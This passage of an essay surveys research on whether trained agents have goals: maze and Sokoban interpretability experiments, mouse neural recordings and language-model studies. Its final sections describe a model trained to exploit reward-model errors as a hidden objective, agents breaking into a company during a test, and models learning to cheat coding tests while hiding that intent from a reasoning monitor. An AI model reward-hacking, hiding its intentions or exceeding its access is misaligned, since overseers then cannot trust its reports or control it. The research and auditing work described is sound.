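"It is after yellow", the sceptic's description of our mouse, is therefore also wrong for an agent that relies on green. The sceptic can still say "it is after high numbers in the green grid". The experiment is a bigger problem for anyone who infers the goal from the reward function. All 100 agents had the same reward function and learned to reach the same object, but a different random seed was enough to make them choose differently in the test.

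### What an earlier goal leaves behind

Later work has tried to predict these choices from an agent's training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes. Twelve agents had one goal object each, and the other 96 had a second stage of training with a goal that could differ from the first. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, running each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects 100 times.

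Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between objects, since each training maze had contained only one. To see whether they did, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent prefers A to B with probability

σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

If object A scores one point more than object B, and B one point more than object C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. So 24 numbers summarise most of what an agent does in 276 situations, and Dennett would call this kind of pattern real.

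Agents still valued the colour or shape of their first goal after a second stage of training that no longer rewarded it. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that has learned to find red crosses may do well with red rings by going to anything red, so it has little reason to learn about rings. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore give the agent quite different preferences.

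Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents, whereas colour mattered more in the earlier mazes. The networks, objects and backgrounds were different, so we can't infer from either result what agents in general will prefer. Brown and Young's more general contribution is a model that replaces the network with a few numbers, simulates how each stage of training would change them, and predicts the agent's choices without examining its weights. The model is good evidence that training history shapes preferences in an orderly way. But the scores describe choices between pictures of objects, and an agent could have the same scores whatever its inner states are about.

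### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the inner workings of one of the agents that Langosco's group had trained. The agent had learned in mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

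Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances in the maze, they could predict which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, although only the steps affect how long the journey takes. These results rule out that the agent always pursues the cheese or always pursues the corner. They also make it unlikely that it was only comparing the number of steps on each route. Nearby cheese seems to attract the agent even when it is behind a wall.

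About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers moved when the cheese moved. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a second maze, copied the numbers from the 11 channels and inserted them while the network was choosing a move in the first maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels' effect on the agent depends mostly, but not entirely, on where the cheese is.

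They then changed just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, setting it to 5.5 in one of the 11 channels. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but it was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the corner.

Mini and colleagues measured this by the geometric mean of the probabilities the agent gave to each step of the direct path to a target. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target gave a higher average than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

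One comparison gave weaker evidence. Averaged over every square of 30 mazes, inserting the 11 channels from a random maze changed the move probabilities by only 1.26%, against 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. For the original 11, the difference is in the expected direction but small, perhaps because the cheese's location doesn't affect the best move at most squares.

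### A map or a motive

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal. But if we compare the agent with the earlier mouse that had a map and a target register, these edits look more like changes to the map. After the edit, the agent acts as though the cheese were somewhere else, and its tendency to approach cheese seems unchanged.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. Adding it made no difference. If the vector were something like a desire for cheese, we might expect adding it to make the agent pursue the cheese more strongly, although the agent's interest may already have been at its maximum.

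Mini and colleagues made a similar vector for the corner by altering the maze so that the path reached further into the top right. Adding this one did attract the agent to the corner, and subtracting it had no effect. They suggest that adding the vector raises the priority of going there. It might instead just make the network respond as if the path went further, since the two mazes they used to calculate the vector differed in that way.

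The experiments also don't show whether the channels represent the location of cheese, of a picture of cheese or of some colour in that picture, because they changed where the cheese was but never replaced it with something else. They do give good evidence that an edited activation stands for a place, since moving the activation moves the agent's destination.

The network receives only an image of 64 by 64 pixels, so anything with the same pixels would produce the same activations. To find out which features of the image matter, we would have to change its colours and shape separately, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did for their agents. Their results may not hold for this network, because their agents were looking for a line and were trained differently. Even if we found that the channels responded to one colour, theories of content would still imply different answers about whether the channels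 represent that colour.

### Plans for pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable, and looking ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without a built-in model of what its moves would do. Its network could in principle have been just a large set of reactions to particular positions.

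Bush and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers used to predict a given fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. Both were far more accurate than probes that received only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the agent had extra time before its first move.

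A probe might pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it had the same choice when pushing the last box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then changed its activations by adding the directions that the probes had learned for "never step here" on the short route and for a turn onto the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random directions of similar size.

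| Layer edited | Walking route: learned directions | Walking route: random directions | Box route: learned directions | Box route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their results varied widely between directions. The learned directions still did much better, especially in the third layer. The agent has states that correspond to moves it has not yet made, and changing those states changes what it goes on to do, so it is hard to maintain that the agent merely reacts to each position.

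Similar agents in other studies seem to plan in the same way. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan directly from individual channels. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right.

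They identified 59 such path channels among the network's 96 channels. Erasing what these channels carried over from one step to the next reduced the share of levels that the agent solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

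Taufeeque and Tucker's group also worked out how the network builds its plan. It starts routes at the boxes and at the targets, and extends them one square at a time until they meet or hit an obstacle. When a route is blocked, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last steps, so another route can replace it. This explanation passed a more demanding test than most explanations of a network's behaviour have passed. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but when the group made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40 by 40 level.

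However, a plan is not the same as a goal. In the experiments with long routes, the edits changed how the boxes reached the targets, but the boxes still had to end up there. If anything in the network specifies this goal, it is presumably whatever makes routes start from targets and stop at them. In the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, the input already labels each square as a wall, a box, a target and so on. The agent with path channels receives coloured pixels, and its first layers begin routes at visual features of boxes and targets. For that agent, we can ask whether the route leads to a target or to something that looks like one, as we asked about cheese.

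### When probes find nothing

Rajcic and Søgaard report seemingly contrary evidence. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, and that the same goal can take so many forms that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

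The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Each network only sorted artificial data points into two classes, and the data for the two tasks came from different distributions. Like AlexNet, these networks aren't agents by Butlin's criterion.

Raw weights are also hard to classify because we can reorder a hidden layer's units, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Even ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. A classifier that takes each weight as input in a fixed position may therefore find no pattern, even if every network has learned the same thing.

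Moreover, if two networks sort the same points differently, their weights must account for the difference. We could usually find out which task a network had learned by running it on examples from both tasks. So the result shows only that simple classifiers can't identify a task from raw weights. The maze and Sokoban studies looked instead at the activations of a single network, where a channel keeps its role from one maze to the next. Rajcic and Søgaard are probably right that no one pattern of weights will identify a goal in every network, but causal abstraction was designed to deal with this.

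Activations can carry information about training even in large models. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) fine-tuned two copies of the language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems. One copy received feedback on every token of an answer, and the other on only a single random token. They consider sparse feedback roughly analogous to a reward given only when an agent succeeds, and they use it as a sign of goal-directedness. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two copies by their activations. When they applied it to models trained on a different set of problems, it still ranked them correctly from sparsest feedback to fullest (one token, ten tokens, every token), though with some noise.

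This is evidence that a difference in training left a recognisable trace. But the classifier detects how often a model received feedback, and connecting that with having a goal requires a further argument. The classifier also could not identify what the goal was, since the models were all learning to do mathematics.

### Progress towards a goal in real mice

Rajcic and Søgaard also appeal to neuroscience. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) trained mice to find water at four places in a small maze, in a fixed order, and then to start again at the first. The researchers changed the four places many times. On their first round of a new task, experienced mice often went straight from the fourth place back to the first, though they had never made that journey. They had learned that the places form a loop, as well as learning particular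 routes.

El-Gaby and colleagues recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven of these mice. About 74% of the neurons responded to what proportion of the journey to its next reward the mouse had completed. A neuron that fired halfway to one reward also fired halfway to the others, however long the journey was and wherever it led.

Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly, because it represents its progress instead. If we looked only at neurons that fire halfway to every reward, we couldn't tell whether a mouse was going to the first place or the third.

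But many of the neurons responded to progress on only one part of the loop, and some fired at a fixed interval after the mouse had taken a particular step. El-Gaby and colleagues think these neurons together store the whole sequence of coming steps, much as the path channels do in Sokoban. The mice may therefore represent where they are going in a form that a search for one "goal neuron" would miss. The recordings show what the neurons' activity correlates with, but we would need to alter that activity to learn what it causes. And since the reward was always water, we can't tell from these results whether the mouse was after water, relief from thirst or the next place in the loop.

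### Models with a hidden objective

Unlike our mouse, language models learn from text, some of which describes how people train and grade language models. A model can therefore have beliefs about the external signal.

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues deliberately produced a clear case in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They first trained a model on documents about errors made by reward models, which are networks that score answers during training. The documents described features of an answer that reward models supposedly overrate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors but not others. Afterwards, it also exploited errors from the second group, which this training had never rewarded.

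That result is easier to explain if the model tends to do whatever it believes reward models like. It rules out the possibility that the model had learned a list of separate habits, because such a list would have contained only the habits that training strengthened. The researchers could change what the model believed about reward models and see its answers change to match, which is the sort of evidence we lacked for the mouse.

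They also asked four teams, who knew nothing about this training, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using methods that included searching its training data, provoking it with unusual prompts and examining its activations. *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates such auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. The three teams' success is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the objective and could check the teams' conclusions against it, which would not be possible for an objective that developed by accident.

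In this model, a goal about something in the environment has a fairly clear influence on behaviour. As with any reward-seeker, the goal influences behaviour through the model's beliefs, so the model would give the same answers even if the documents were wrong.

Models may also start to think about their graders without anyone intending it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents which broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the test's scorer worked. Conclusions about what motivates such agents often depend partly on what the agents write as they work, so it matters how far this writing can be trusted.

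### How far written reasoning shows causes

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or act. Because each word becomes part of the input for the next, a sentence about the grader can affect what the model does. But a model may write a sentence that makes no difference to its answer, or be influenced by something it never mentions.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the change, so they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. In most settings, the reasoning mentioned the hint in some of these cases, but often in fewer than 20%. So if a model's reasoning never mentions a grader, we can't conclude that beliefs about the grader didn't affect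 its behaviour.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its intentions. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read the reasoning of another that was learning to write code. This caught attempts to cheat the tests much more effectively than looking only at the code and the actions. But when they also penalised the second model strongly enough for reasoning that looked like cheating, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention.

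Rajcic and Søgaard worry instead that people who read such records by hand add a good deal of their own interpretation. They would rather observe agents in realistic simulations than try to measure goals. Simulations can show what an agent will do, but they bring back the problem from CoinRun, where several descriptions fitted the same behaviour until someone changed the right feature of the environment. Interpretation matters less if we change a piece of reasoning and observe the effect, as Bush and colleagues did with a plan. We can replace "the grader only checks the final number" with "the grader reads every step", let the model continue, and see whether it now does the work properly. If it does, the sentence about the grader affects the model's decision rather than just describing it.
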